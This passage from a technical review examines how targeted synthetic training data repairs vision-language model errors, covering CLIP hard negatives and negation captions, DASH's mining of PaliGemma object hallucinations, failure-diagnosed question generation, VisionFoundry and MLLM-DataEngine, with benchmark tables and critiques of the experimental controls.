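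DAC-LLM, which was trained on hard negatives with replaced words, ranked the original caption above the hard negative 87.6% of the time, 26 points more than CLIP. But on the reworded captions it did no better than guessing, and five points worse than CLIP. In 38.7% of cases, it ranked the original caption above the hard negative but an equally correct rewording below it, compared with 14.9% for CLIP.

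Kamath and colleagues explain this as the model learning to detect altered captions, and the average scores support that explanation. In the word-replacement test, DAC-LLM's scores averaged 0.160 for original captions, 0.134 for hard negatives and 0.131 for hard positives, so it penalized harmless changes as much as harmful ones.

The results for swapped phrases are less worrying. NegCLIP improved by 10.4 points on original captions and 8.5 points on reordered ones, so most of the improvement carried over. The other models show a similar pattern. Hard negatives therefore do not always cause the most severe damage, which came from particular training methods and affected replaced words.

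### What adding rewordings repaired

Kamath and colleagues then used a language model to reword 591,753 captions and trained CLIP on the rewordings together with hard negatives. Compared with training on hard negatives alone, this raised accuracy on captions with replaced words from 58.5% to 63.9%. But both correct captions beat the hard negative in only 58.0% of cases, up from 55.7%, because accuracy on the original captions fell by almost five points. The differences were small for swapped phrases. The repair left most of the problem unsolved, since people ranked the captions correctly in 97% to 100% of a sample.

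Training on rewordings without hard negatives caused the opposite error. Accuracy on original captions with replaced-word negatives fell to 58.5%, below the original CLIP's, apparently because the model had learned that small changes in wording never matter.

The rewordings also had to match the kind of change being tested. A model trained on hard negatives and hard positives that only replaced words was still inconsistent when words were swapped. In 26.5% of swap cases, it ranked exactly one of the two correct captions above the hard negative, compared with 21.7% for CLIP.

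Looser paraphrases had mixed effects. Kamath and colleagues write that adding them to SVLC's training made the model more sensitive to harmless changes, but their figures show this only for swaps. With replaced words, the share of inconsistent rankings fell from 39.9% to 29.8%, but accuracy on the original captions also fell, from 76.6% to 64.3%. A later method, READ, trains CLIP to give paraphrases similar vectors. *Enhancing Compositional Reasoning in CLIP via Reconstruction and Alignment of Text Descriptions* (2025) reports that READ needs only one paraphrase per caption and that extra ones added little to the model's ability to interpret how words combine.

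Fine-tuning may cause trouble with rewordings even without hard negatives. In *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (2026), fine-tuning a text-only model with hard negatives almost eliminated its errors on a negation test, but its success at retrieving paraphrases fell from 0.704 to 0.656. A similar model trained without hard negatives fell to 0.655, so the loss probably came from the fine-tuning itself.

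Much of the damage to CLIP's other abilities also came from fine-tuning on ordinary captions. Kamath and colleagues write in their main text that their models do not lose overall performance, but their appendix shows a large drop on ImageNet. CLIP started at 63.3% accuracy. Fine-tuning on ordinary COCO captions lowered this to 53.2%, which accounts for about ten of the roughly 13 points lost. Training with hard negatives lowered it further to 50.4%, and adding hard positives did not recover the loss (49.9%).

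### Synthetic captions about what is absent

CLIP also tends to ignore negation. In one multiple-choice test, it chose the correct caption 82% of the time when that caption described what was in the image, but 3% when it described what was not. CLIP can give a caption such as "there is no dog" a high score for a picture of a dog because it responds mainly to the word "dog".

An earlier repair, CoN-CLIP, replaced this error with another. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, found that CoN-CLIP separated "dog" from "no dog" but gave almost the same vector to every negated caption. It had learned to detect negation but not to track what was absent. They attribute this to training captions that followed a single template.

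Their own repair uses more varied captions. For about ten million web images, a language model suggested plausible but absent objects, and an object detector checked that they were absent. The language model then wrote three captions per image that mentioned the absent objects. A second dataset paired each image with one correct caption and three incorrect ones, so that CLIP could also train on multiple-choice questions.

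Alhamoud and colleagues compared these with a generic-data control, the original captions for the same images. For retrieval, the table gives the percentage of queries that returned the right image or video in the top five results.

| Fine-tuning data for CLIP | Images, ordinary queries | Images, negated queries | Images, multiple choice | Videos, ordinary queries | Videos, negated queries | Videos, multiple choice |
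|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 54.8 | 48.0 | 39.2 | 50.6 | 45.8 | 32.1 |
| Original captions | 58.8 | 54.5 | 34.7 | 53.7 | 49.9 | 30.8 |
| Negated captions | 58.5 | 57.8 | 47.3 | 54.1 | 53.5 | 41.5 |
| Negated captions and multiple choice | 54.2 | 51.9 | 54.4 | 46.9 | 43.9 | 44.9 |

Negated captions improved image retrieval on negated queries by 9.8 points, but the original captions account for 6.5 of those points. On multiple-choice questions, the original captions made CLIP worse, so all of the improvement came from the negated captions. Ordinary retrieval was about as good as in the control.

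Adding multiple-choice training, with a weight of only 1% in the loss, raised the multiple-choice scores further but made retrieval worse. CLIP's video retrieval fell below its level before any fine-tuning, for both ordinary and negated queries. The trade-off was milder when training started from NegCLIP, whose score on multiple-choice questions about images rose from 28.6% to 56.2% with no loss in ordinary retrieval.

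Ordinary retrieval was the only test of whether the repair damaged skills other than negation. Alhamoud and colleagues also report only a combined multiple-choice score for the repaired models, so a shift from wrongly saying objects are present to wrongly saying they are absent would be hard to detect.

Later tests suggest that such repairs often depend on the training captions. *Not Just What's There* (2026) reports that CoN-CLIP answered 99.7% of questions correctly on captions like those in its training data, but its scores on two ordinary benchmarks fell by two to three points. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models on unusual combinations of objects. NegCLIP and a model fine-tuned on synthetic negated captions were more likely than the original CLIP to retrieve images containing the object that the query had excluded. Both papers propose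 methods that leave CLIP's weights unchanged. The first adds a separate component, and the second adjusts CLIP's internal vectors during use.

However, fine-tuning for negation does not always reduce general performance. *TNG-CLIP* (2025) describes a method that creates negated captions during training, and reports results similar to the original CLIP's on eight ordinary benchmarks, with slightly better results on four of them, including COCO.

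## Training PaliGemma to stop seeing absent objects: DASH

CLIP struggles with negation in captions that name an absent object. VLMs that answer questions make a related mistake, called object hallucination, when they answer yes to whether an absent object is in a picture. PaliGemma-3B, a small VLM from Google, reports a leopard in certain photographs of beads and an apple in pictures of colorful rubber boots. In *DASH* (2025), Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein searched a web collection for groups of such images, then trained PaliGemma on them.

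### Searching with words and with optimized images

The search covers 380 kinds of objects. For each one, a language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes where the object often appears, without mentioning the object. For a hummingbird, one description is of a bird feeder in a garden. DASH uses CLIP to find matching pictures in ReLAION-5B, a cleaned-up version of LAION-5B. It keeps a picture if PaliGemma reports that the object is there but a separate object detector finds almost no sign of it. It then looks for more pictures like the ones it kept, removes near-duplicates and clusters the rest by similarity.

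The first method can only find scenes that a language model describes. The second method starts from the same descriptions but turns each into a picture with an image generator. Over 25 steps, it adjusts the generator's inputs so that PaliGemma becomes more likely to answer yes while the detector still finds no object. The resulting picture then replaces the text as the search query, so the failures DASH collects are still real photographs.

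In one case, the generator started from a description of cracks in a rock, and PaliGemma gave a 4% probability that the picture showed a leopard. Optimization raised the probability to 79% and filled the picture with beads. A search for similar images then found real photographs of beads in which PaliGemma also detected leopards. Another search started from scented lotions and led to bath bombs, where PaliGemma wrongly detected a bathtub.

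For PaliGemma, the text queries led to 1,892 clusters and the optimized images led to 3,895. Some of the additional clusters are unlike anything the text queries describe. For "ptarmigan", a mountain bird, the text queries led to seven clusters with 613 images, including many mountain landscapes. Augustin and colleagues suspect that PaliGemma learned the word partly from places such as Ptarmigan Peak. The optimized images led to 21 clusters with 5,079 images, including auroras and surreal artwork.

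Optimization needs access to the model's internal calculations and takes about 50 seconds per picture, or some 260 hours on one processor for all 380 objects. Its advantage also seems to depend on searching a very large collection, since an optimized picture of an unusual scene is of little use if the collection has no photographs like it. In *GHOST*, Yazdan Parast, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) ran both methods on COCO's 118,000 images with a different VLM, Qwen2.5-VL. Text queries found 57 failures and optimized images found 42.

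A cluster contains only pictures that PaliGemma got wrong, so it is not quite a failure slice. The bath-bomb cluster has 31 images, but that number doesn't show how many other pictures of bath bombs PaliGemma got right. A repair could therefore fix the whole cluster and still introduce errors on similar pictures that the search had discarded.

### Why the repair needs pictures that do contain the object

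The correct answer for every image in the clusters is "no". A model trained only on them could learn to answer "no" to every question about whether an object is present, and would then get every held-out failure right. For each kind of object, Augustin and colleagues therefore trained PaliGemma on 200 misleading images and 400 images that do contain the object.

They pooled the misleading images from both searches and held out one whole cluster per object for testing. To reduce labeling mistakes, they kept a training image only if two other VLMs, Llama 3.2 Vision and Qwen2-VL, both labeled the object as absent. They trained PaliGemma with LoRA for five passes through the data.

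In their first attempt, Augustin and colleagues took the images containing the object from ReLAION-5B. PaliGemma then answered correctly on 77.7% of the held-out misleading images. But on Objects365, a collection of everyday scenes with many labeled objects, the share of present objects it recognized fell from 69.0% to 56.6%. They suggest this happened because the retrieved photographs showed their objects prominently, whereas objects in Objects365 are often small. Adding "yes" examples is therefore not enough if they show only easy cases.

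For the final repair, they replaced the retrieved photographs of Objects365 objects with images from the Objects365 training set. Recognition rose to 73.0% on Objects365 and also improved on ImageNet and COCO, but accuracy on the held-out misleading images fell to 57.6%.

The table gives percentages, except for captioning, where the score measures how closely a caption matches human-written captions. The captioning and question-answering rows each average two benchmarks.

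| Test | Before | First repair | Final repair |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Held-out clusters, object absent | 0.0 | 77.7 | 57.6 |
| DASH-B, all images | 56.4 | – | 68.0 |
| DASH-B, object absent | 26.4 | – | 45.9 |
| DASH-B, object present | 86.4 | – | 90.0 |
| ImageNet, object present | 90.0 | 90.0 | 93.4 |
| COCO, object present | 84.0 | 80.4 | 88.8 |
| Objects365, object present | 69.0 | 56.6 | 73.0 |
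| AMBER, whether an object exists | 93.2 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| R-Bench, relations between objects | 79.9 | 81.0 | 80.2 |
| POPE, whether an object exists | 87.2 | – | 86.4 |
| Captioning score | 101.0 | 100.4 | 99.2 |
| Question answering | 70.4 | 69.2 | 69.5 |

### How far the repair carries over

The 57.6% on held-out clusters is a repair rate, because these clusters contain only images that PaliGemma originally got wrong. Some of these errors were probably close calls, since the unrepaired model switched to "no" on at least 11% of the misleading images when Augustin and colleagues slightly reworded the question. The repair rate is well above that, and the final model also became better at recognizing objects that are present. A general tendency to answer "no" would have made it worse at this, so PaliGemma does seem to have learned to better distinguish present objects from absent ones.

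Augustin and colleagues built the DASH-B benchmark from the results of their searches and kept its images out of the training data. It has 2,682 images covering 70 kinds of objects. Half of the images contain the object and come from Flickr. The other half had misled PaliGemma or one of two other VLMs, and two people confirmed that the object was absent from them. A model that always answers "no" would therefore score 50%.

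On the images without the object, PaliGemma's accuracy rose by 19.5 points. This reduced its errors by about a quarter, a much smaller share than on the held-out clusters. How Augustin and colleagues selected the images probably explains part of the difference. They put an image in DASH-B only if it fooled both Llama 3.2 Vision and Qwen2-VL, but trained PaliGemma only on images that both models got right. DASH-B therefore tests whether training on easier misleading images helps with harder ones. After training, PaliGemma still saw an absent object in more than half of the harder images.

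DASH-B is also the benchmark closest to the training data, because the same searches supplied the misleading images for both. Results on the other benchmarks are mixed. On AMBER's questions about whether an object exists, accuracy rose by only 2.2 points, but this removed about a third of the remaining errors. R-Bench hardly changed. Question-answering scores fell by about a point, and nearly all of the loss in captioning came from COCO, where the score dropped from 124.5 to 121.3. The repair data contained only yes/no questions, so replay with captions and other kinds of questions might have prevented these losses.

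Augustin and colleagues did not compare their fine-tuned model with a copy of PaliGemma trained on ordinary pictures with and without each object, using the same question. Without that control, it is unclear how much of the effect came from the misleading images and how much from practice with yes/no questions.

### Two figures for the original model

Augustin and colleagues give two figures for how often the original PaliGemma recognized objects present in DASH-B images. The appendix table on the repair gives 86.4%, while another appendix table and the project's leaderboard give 97.7%. All three sources give 26.4% for its accuracy on images without the object. Overall accuracy before the repair was therefore either 56.4% or 62.0%, and the repair raised it by either 11.6 or 6.0 points.

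The choice of figure also affects how to interpret the gain. The repair improved recognition of present objects by 3.6 points relative to the lower figure but reduced it by 7.7 points relative to the higher one. In the second case, the repair might only have made PaliGemma less likely to answer yes.

A simple model of yes/no decisions makes this more precise. Suppose that PaliGemma says yes when its evidence for an object exceeds a threshold, and that the evidence follows normal distributions with equal spread for present and absent objects. Let $T$ be the share of present objects that it recognizes and $F$ the share of absent objects that it wrongly sees. Raising the threshold lowers both, but leaves

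$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(T) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

unchanged, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The repair reduced $F$ from 73.6% to 54.1%. If $T$ started at 86.4%, a higher threshold alone would have lowered it to about 72%, far below the measured 90.0%. If $T$ started at 97.7%, a higher threshold alone would have left it at about 93%, which is better than the repaired model did.

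The lower starting figure is probably the right comparison, because it appears in the same table as the repaired model's results and because recognition also rose on ImageNet, COCO and Objects365. The two tables may use different photographs in which the object is present, so the repaired model's 90.0% may not be comparable with the leaderboard's 97.7%.

### What a small drop on POPE can mean

POPE tests whether models can tell if everyday objects appear in COCO photographs, and PaliGemma's accuracy on it fell by 0.8 points after the repair. Even if the repair did carry over to these photographs, POPE leaves little room to show the kind of improvement DASH aims at. In *RePOPE* (2025), Neuhaus and Hein report that, per 3,000 questions, PaliGemma missed 340 objects and saw only 46 that were labeled absent. Removing all 46 errors would raise accuracy by just 1.5 points.

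Many of POPE's labels are also wrong. Neuhaus and Hein had two people check all 500 photographs. Among the questions labeled "yes", 9.3% had the wrong label and another 13.8% were ambiguous. For questions labeled "no", the figures were 1.7% and 4.3%. When they corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous questions, PaliGemma's count of missed objects fell from 340 to 157, because many of the original 340 were correct "no" answers or answers to ambiguous questions.

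POPE's labels are least reliable on the questions that models seem to get wrong. PaliGemma answered yes to 137 of the 4,500 questions labeled "no" in the three versions of POPE. Augustin and colleagues checked these and found that the object was present in 35 cases and ambiguous in 31, which leaves 71 clear errors. *SpecLook* (2026) reports a similar result for a system that sometimes answers after a single look at the image. Of 234 such answers that POPE counted as wrong, 137 were right under the corrected labels and 41 were removed as ambiguous.

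The repaired PaliGemma's 0.8-point loss equals about 24 answers per 3,000 questions. The model may have become worse at finding objects in cluttered scenes, or it may have answered "no" to more questions that POPE wrongly labels "yes". Testing both versions on the corrected labels would help distinguish these explanations.

DASH's own images have labeling errors too. Augustin and colleagues checked ten pictures per object from the optimized search for PaliGemma. The object was present in 5.2% of them and ambiguous in 7.8%, mostly because the detector had systematic trouble with a few objects. It did not count trucks or vans as cars, for example. Requiring the two other VLMs to agree should have removed many of these errors from the training data, but Augustin and colleagues describe no such filter for the held-out clusters. The repaired model may therefore have lost credit for correctly answering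 "yes" on some of those images.

### The same picture with a different question

Whether PaliGemma reports an absent object depends strongly on how the question is worded. Its original training included questions of the form "Is [object] in the image?", whereas DASH used questions about whether one can *see* the object. Before any repair, Augustin and colleagues tried other wordings on the misleading images they had found.

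| Wording of the question | Wrong "yes" answers, images found by text | Wrong "yes" answers, images found by optimization |
|---|---:|---:|
| Can a bathtub be seen in the image? | 86.1% | 87.8% |
| Is there a bathtub in this image? | 71.7% | 64.3% |
| Is bathtub visible in the image? | 46.7% | 38.5% |
| Is bathtub in the image? | 34.8% | 27.8% |

When questions used the wording from its original training, PaliGemma avoided 65% to 72% of the errors without any repair. The final repair avoided a smaller share on the held-out clusters, although those images were different. The pictures are therefore only part of the problem, since PaliGemma can often tell that the object is absent but does not use this ability when the question is less familiar. The comparison covers only pictures without the object, so the familiar wording may also make PaliGemma miss more objects that are present.

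When asked the same question, two LLaVA-NeXT models that had not been trained on this wording still answered yes for 69% to 91% of the images that had misled them. This supports the view that PaliGemma benefits from familiarity with the wording, rather than from the question simply being clearer.

The repair could have the same limitation as the original training, because its "no" examples use DASH's question and the model might partly learn how to answer that question. The gain on AMBER suggests that some of the improvement extends beyond it. A more direct test would ask the repaired model about the same held-out images in several wordings, but Augustin and colleagues compared wordings only on unrepaired models.

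### Failures that the first search missed

Augustin and colleagues pooled the clusters from both searches before choosing which ones to hold out, so a held-out cluster could come from either search, and both searches could contribute to its object's training data. The experiment therefore did not test whether a repair reaches failures that the search behind its training data missed. They could have tested this by training PaliGemma on clusters found by text and testing it on clusters found only by optimization, such as the beads that it mistook for leopards.

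Holding out whole clusters is still a harder test than holding out random images, because it keeps similar images from being split between training and testing. However, one object can have several related clusters. Many of the clusters in which PaliGemma wrongly sees a ptarmigan are pictures of mountains, and training on some of these could easily help with the others. The 57.6% repair rate therefore does not show whether training on mountain pictures would also stop PaliGemma from seeing ptarmigans in auroras.

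Augustin and colleagues also did not search the repaired model for new failures. The optimized search would be especially useful for this, because it adapts to the model's current answers and does not depend on a fixed list of scenes. A search for the opposite error, where a VLM misses visible objects, would also be useful, since the first repair had made PaliGemma miss many objects in Objects365. Augustin and colleagues built a trial version of this search and ran it on one of the unrepaired LLaVA-NeXT models, but they found the object detector less reliable for this purpose.

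Later work has mostly used DASH's training recipe or its benchmark. Yazdan Parast and colleagues follow the recipe with generated images. Their method, GHOST, changes a COCO photograph until a VLM detects an object that isn't there, for example by making a banana's stem look like the edge of a knife. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on such images and on generated images that do contain the objects. Because both kinds are synthetic, the model could not succeed by answering "no" to anything that looks generated.

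Accuracy on POPE rose from 88.7% to 93.2%, while the captioning score fell from 72.8 to 71.5 and question answering barely changed. The POPE gain is much better than PaliGemma's result, but POPE is closer to this repair's training data, since both start from COCO photographs. Yazdan Parast and colleagues call the experiment a small toy setup and compare the repaired model only with the original.

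Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FINER*, trained VLMs on a different kind of misleading question and used DASH as one of their tests. These questions describe an image correctly except for one detail, such as the color of a car's bumper. The training examples include both true and false descriptions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The training raised the DASH scores of two InternVL-3.5 models by 6.2 and 5.5 points.

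The same training greatly improved LLaVA-1.6 on questions like those in the training data. On one of Xiao and colleagues' two benchmarks, its accuracy on questions about several objects at once rose from 25.3% to 48.4%. But its DASH score fell from 58.0% to 57.4%. RLAIF-V, an earlier method for reducing hallucinations, lowered its base model's DASH score from 79.0% to 76.3%, even though the model improved on several other hallucination tests.

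## Synthetic training data written from a diagnosis of a model's errors

DASH collects more pictures of the kind that misleads a model, without diagnosing the cause of the errors. *Learning from Reasoning Failures via Synthetic Data Generation* (Stan, Aflalo and colleagues, 2025) uses a stronger model to analyze each wrong answer, propose a possible cause and write new training questions that need the same reasoning. Qi and Wang instead train directly on the mined failures.

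### From a wrong answer to new questions

The model under repair was LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open VLM, and the stronger model was GPT-4o. Both answered the training questions from four benchmarks: VizWiz (photographs from visually impaired people), InfoVQA (infographics), ScienceQA (school science) and OK-VQA (questions that need outside knowledge). Stan and colleagues kept the questions that LLaVA got wrong and GPT-4o got right.

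For each of these, GPT-4o received the picture, the question, the correct answer and LLaVA's answer. It described the picture, named details that might have misled LLaVA, reconstructed the steps LLaVA might have taken and proposed ten new questions that target the same weakness. It also wrote a short answer to each question and, when the method required a new picture, a prompt for an image generator.

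In one example from OK-VQA, the question is whether a coffee mug or a pillow is more likely to be in the room. The prompt describes a modern office with desks, chairs and computers, so the answer is the mug. The question does not mention an office, so LLaVA has to recognize one and infer what people keep there. GPT-4o then rated each finished example from 1 to 3, and Stan and colleagues kept only those rated 3, meaning that the answer is the only correct one.

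For InfoVQA and ScienceQA, GPT-4o wrote new questions about the original pictures, because image generators draw text and diagrams badly. The OK-VQA examples used generated pictures, and the VizWiz examples used both original and generated ones. The filter rejected 81% of the VizWiz examples with generated pictures but only 5% of the InfoVQA examples. Three of the researchers rated 200 examples, and the answers averaged 2.78 out of 3 for correctness. They did not check whether GPT-4o's explanations of LLaVA's errors were right.

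The result was 553,992 examples. Of these, 128,667 came from 607 failures on OK-VQA, more than 200 per failure. Over half of the examples came from failures on VizWiz, but the paper reports no VizWiz scores. None of its models trained on more than 124,922 synthetic examples.

### The comparison with real data

Stan and colleagues repeated LLaVA's second training stage on its original 624,610 examples with pictures, plus the synthetic ones. As a control, they replaced the synthetic examples with each benchmark's own training questions. The table gives percent accuracy.

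| Benchmark | No added data | Real questions | Same number of synthetic questions | Largest synthetic set |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| InfoVQA (10,074 added) | 26.7 | 31.6 | 30.8 | 34.3 (86,000 added) |
| ScienceQA (5,585 added) | 70.7 | 70.0 | 71.8 | 73.0 (21,984 added) |
| OK-VQA (9,009 added) | 57.0 | 54.3 | 61.3 | 61.5 (124,922 added) |

On these unconditioned tests, synthetic questions did better than the same number of real ones on two of the three benchmarks. The 13% boost that Stan and colleagues report on OK-VQA is a relative improvement over the model trained with real questions. Compared with no added data, the gain is 4.3 points.

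The OK-VQA control is weaker than it looks. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), who also trained this model, report in *MLLM-DataEngine* that LLaVA's original training mix already includes OK-VQA. The control therefore probably repeated 9,009 questions that LLaVA would have trained on anyway, while the synthetic set added new ones. This would also explain why LLaVA failed so few OK-VQA training questions. On InfoVQA, the real questions clearly helped, and they helped slightly more than an equal number of synthetic ones. The synthetic set did better only when it was several times larger.

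### How much the diagnosis contributes

The gains could come from the diagnosis, the extra training or information supplied by GPT-4o. Stan and colleagues did not run the control that would best separate these explanations, in which GPT-4o writes the same number of questions from randomly chosen training items, including ones LLaVA answered correctly. However, their appendix shows how training on examples written from each benchmark's failures affected scores on the other benchmarks, rounded to whole percentages.

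| Source of the failures | Examples added | InfoVQA | ScienceQA | OK-VQA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 27 | 71 | 57 |
| InfoVQA | 62,461 | 33 | 71 | 57 |
| ScienceQA | 21,984 | 26 | 73 | 56 |
| OK-VQA | 62,461 | 27 | 71 | 61 |
| VizWiz | 62,461 | 26 | 71 | 59 |

GPT-4o wrote all of these examples, and three of the four sets are the same size. Each benchmark improved most with examples written from LLaVA's failures on that benchmark, so neither the number of examples nor GPT-4o's authorship is enough to explain the gains. But examples written from InfoVQA failures also resemble InfoVQA in subject and style. The table therefore shows that targeting a benchmark helps, but it doesn't show that targeting the questions LLaVA got wrong helps.

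When Qwen2-VL-7B, a smaller VLM, replaced GPT-4o in writing the diagnoses and examples, accuracy was 2% lower on InfoVQA and 6.5% lower on OK-VQA, enough to cancel about all of the OK-VQA gain. Qwen's diagnoses were less detailed, its questions were more repetitive, and its examples scored lower in the filter. The comparison doesn't isolate which of these differences caused the drop.

Data targeted at LLaVA's failures also helped other models. A VLM built on the small language model Gemma-2B gained 8.0 points on InfoVQA, more than LLaVA gained from the same mixture. This suggests that much of the data covers skills that many models lack, rather than errors specific to LLaVA.

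With 62,461 examples from each dataset, Stan and colleagues' data scored higher on all three source benchmarks than three other synthetic datasets, which do not start from a model's failures. It did not have the highest score on any of the five other benchmarks. With twice as many examples, it led on four of those five, by at most 0.6 points. The datasets also differ in subject and answer length, so their scores show only roughly how much diagnosis helps.

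A narrower experiment added 10,579 examples written to correct failures to recognize objects. Accuracy rose from 20.6% to 52.0% on iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals, and from 39.6% to 96.4% on a two-way test with pictures of pets. It fell slightly on two of the six tests. A capable VLM that scores 39.6% on a two-way test is probably mishandling the question format or favoring one option, rather than failing to recognize the animal. Some of the largest gains may therefore reflect little improvement in recognizing objects.

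Without the filter, accuracy with the largest sets fell from 73.0% to 72.2% on ScienceQA. On OK-VQA, it fell to 58.8%, from 61.5% according to the results table or 63.3% according to the text.

### VisionFoundry: known weaknesses without mined errors

*VisionFoundry* (Zhou, Yin and colleagues, 2026) starts from ten skills on which VLMs had performed poorly in earlier benchmarks, such as judging depth, viewpoint and the direction an object faces, instead of searching for one model's errors. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failure* (2026) calls this kind of data generation open-loop, because the failures of the model being trained do not guide it.

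Given only the name of a skill, GPT-5.2 lists objects, attributes, scenes and styles. The system combines these at random, and GPT-5.2 turns each combination into a question, an answer and an image prompt that states the answer explicitly. For depth, the question might be whether a dumpster or a candle is closer to the camera. An image generator produces the image, and another VLM, Gemini-3-Pro, checks whether the image matches the answer. If it doesn't, the system can edit the image or discard the example. Zhou and colleagues kept 1,000 examples for each skill.

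They audited the filter by hand, which nobody had done for SafeFix. Of 140 generated examples, the filter accepted 100, and 99 of those were correct. It rejected 30 of the 31 incorrect examples and 10 correct ones.

They then trained three VLMs on the 10,000 examples, without replay. The scores below are averages over four runs. The first four rows cover the kinds of skill that the data target.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Llama-3.2-11B | MiMo-VL-7B |
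|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MMVP, pairs of similar pictures | 35.3 → 42.0 | 42.7 → 46.7 | 43.3 → 57.3 |
| CV-Bench, 2D | 67.3 → 72.4 | 70.4 → 71.7 | 74.3 → 79.0 |
| CV-Bench, 3D | 66.0 → 76.5 | 74.4 → 75.3 | 72.3 → 83.7 |
| RealWorldQA | 65.0 → 66.9 | 63.0 → 64.6 | 65.9 → 67.5 |
| BLINK, varied visual tasks | 48.1 → 47.9 | 34.3 → 35.5 | 58.9 → 58.7 |
| MMMU, college subjects | 48.0 → 47.1 | 40.1 → 40.7 | 49.4 → 52.3 |
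| MMStar, general reasoning | 55.7 → 54.5 | 49.0 → 50.9 | 53.7 → 62.7 |
| MMBench, general skills | 75.8 → 76.1 | 66.6 → 73.8 | 50.5 → 81.6 |
| OCRBench, reading text | 82.7 → 82.4 | 75.4 → 75.2 | 83.3 → 82.9 |
| LEGO, spatial puzzles | 15.8 → 14.4 | 5.3 → 6.2 | 24.0 → 28.8 |

All three models improved on every targeted benchmark. Qwen's results on untargeted benchmarks were mixed, with losses of about one point on MMMU, MMStar and the LEGO puzzles. The improvement in simpler spatial skills did not carry over to the puzzles, which test spatial reasoning.

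MiMo's gain of 31 points on MMBench is too large to attribute to 10,000 questions about depth and position. Zhou and colleagues trained and tested MiMo with its usual step-by-step reasoning turned off, and the training probably taught it to answer properly in that mode. Some of MiMo's gains on the targeted benchmarks may have the same cause, so Qwen is the better test of the method.

Zhou and colleagues also trained ten copies of Qwen, each on the 1,000 examples for a single skill. All ten copies scored between 71.5 and 74.0 on the 3D part of CV-Bench, up from 66.0 before training. Examples about color raised the score to 73.7 and examples about depth order raised it to 72.4, even though this part of the benchmark tests depth and distance. Most of the 10.5-point gain in the main experiment therefore seems to come from something the ten sets share.

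Generic practice with picture questions accounts for only part of the gain. When Zhou and colleagues trained on real photographs with model-written questions, the result was 5.3 points lower than with the synthetic set about orientation. In a stricter comparison, they kept the questions the same and replaced each photograph with a picture generated from its caption. Training on the generated pictures still gave a result 2.6 points higher, possibly because they show more plainly what the caption mentions.

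The method also works without a stronger model to check the examples. The 3D score still rose by 9.2 points when the original Qwen checked the data for its own training and an open image generator made the pictures. Stronger models still helped, mainly by writing the questions and prompts.

### MLLM-DataEngine: weighting the next batch

A diagnosis becomes outdated once training changes the model, so in the first version of *MLLM-DataEngine*, Zhao, Ouyang and colleagues (2023) repeated the cycle of testing, generating data and training. They ran the VLM MiniGPT-4 on MMBench, had GPT-4 sort its wrong answers into 18 question types, and generated more questions for the types with lower scores. They gave GPT-4 two wrong answers of the chosen type as examples. The first round produced 5,000 new questions and the second 18,000.

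More rounds did not always help. With LoRA training, the smaller model's score on the MMBench test split rose from 42.3% to 48.6% between rounds when it was trained only to choose an answer, but fell from 38.7% to 37.6% when it was also trained to explain the answer.

The 2026 revision uses stronger VLMs and a different benchmark, SEED-Bench, which divides questions about images into nine abilities. The system collects the questions that the model got wrong and removes near-duplicates. It chooses the ability for each new question with a probability proportional to

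$$r_i = \sqrt{1-a_i},$$

where $a_i$ is the model's accuracy on ability $i$. GPT-4 then receives ten of the model's failures on that ability, along with a written description of a new image, and writes a question and answer.

The square root reduces the differences in weight between abilities. LLaVA-1.5 started with 27.1% accuracy on reading text in images and 76.1% on visual reasoning. Its error rate was three times as high on reading text as on visual reasoning, but the formula gives reading text only 1.75 times the weight. Questions that test reading text therefore make up about 16% of the new questions, compared with 11% if all nine abilities had equal weight.

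Each round trained LLaVA on its original data plus all the questions generated so far, which numbered 80,000 in the first round, 170,000 by the second and 220,000 by the third.

| Test | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SEED-Bench, all abilities | 66.0 | 67.7 | 68.3 | 68.6 |
| Reading text | 27.1 | 47.1 | 67.1 | 60.0 |
| Object attributes | 66.9 | 70.0 | 71.7 | 72.1 |
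| Counting | 57.4 | 60.0 | 58.5 | 58.2 |
| Interaction between objects | 73.2 | 71.1 | 69.1 | 72.2 |
| Scene understanding | 74.9 | 73.8 | 74.6 | 74.3 |
| MMBench | 66.7 | 67.5 | 67.6 | 67.2 |
| VizWiz | 49.1 | 51.3 | 49.0 | 52.9 |

Some old failures returned even though the earlier data stayed in the mix. The counting score rose 2.5 points in the first round, but only 0.8 points of that gain remained by the third. The score for reading text fell seven points in the last round, but the benchmark has only 85 such questions, so the drop amounts to six answers and could be chance. New kinds of failure could not appear in these results, because the nine abilities stay the same in every round.

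The overall gain is also a poor measure of whether the weakest abilities improved. About 4,600 of SEED-Bench's roughly 14,000 image questions are about object attributes. These account for roughly two thirds of LLaVA's extra correct answers, although its accuracy on attributes was already slightly above average. The percentage gain in reading text was much larger but added only 28 correct answers.

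To test the weighting, Zhao and colleagues trained MiniGPT4-v2 separately on two sets of 90,000 generated questions, one drawn with the weighting and the other with equal shares for each ability. They report larger gains on the model's weak abilities with the weighted set. Both sets contain questions written from failures, so the comparison tests only how many questions each ability should get.

Exchanging the data between models is a stronger test of the diagnosis, and it showed that using a model's own failures rather than another model's added very little. LLaVA reached 68.5% on SEED-Bench when trained on questions written from MiniGPT4-v2's failures, and 68.6% when trained on questions written from its own. MiniGPT4-v2 scored 0.7 points lower with LLaVA's data than with its own.

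The format of the questions mattered more. SEED-Bench is a multiple-choice test, and the generated data include multiple-choice questions. When the data had only direct-answer questions, three rounds raised LLaVA's SEED-Bench score by 1.3 points instead of 2.5, and its MMBench score fell by half a point.

### Infinity-Parser2: a taxonomy of failures

In *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply a similar cycle to document parsing, the conversion of page images into structured text. They run the current model on a set of benchmarks, inspect the pages and categories with the lowest scores, and label each failure by document type, page element and layout. For example, the model might fail on a table in a multi-column page of a financial report.

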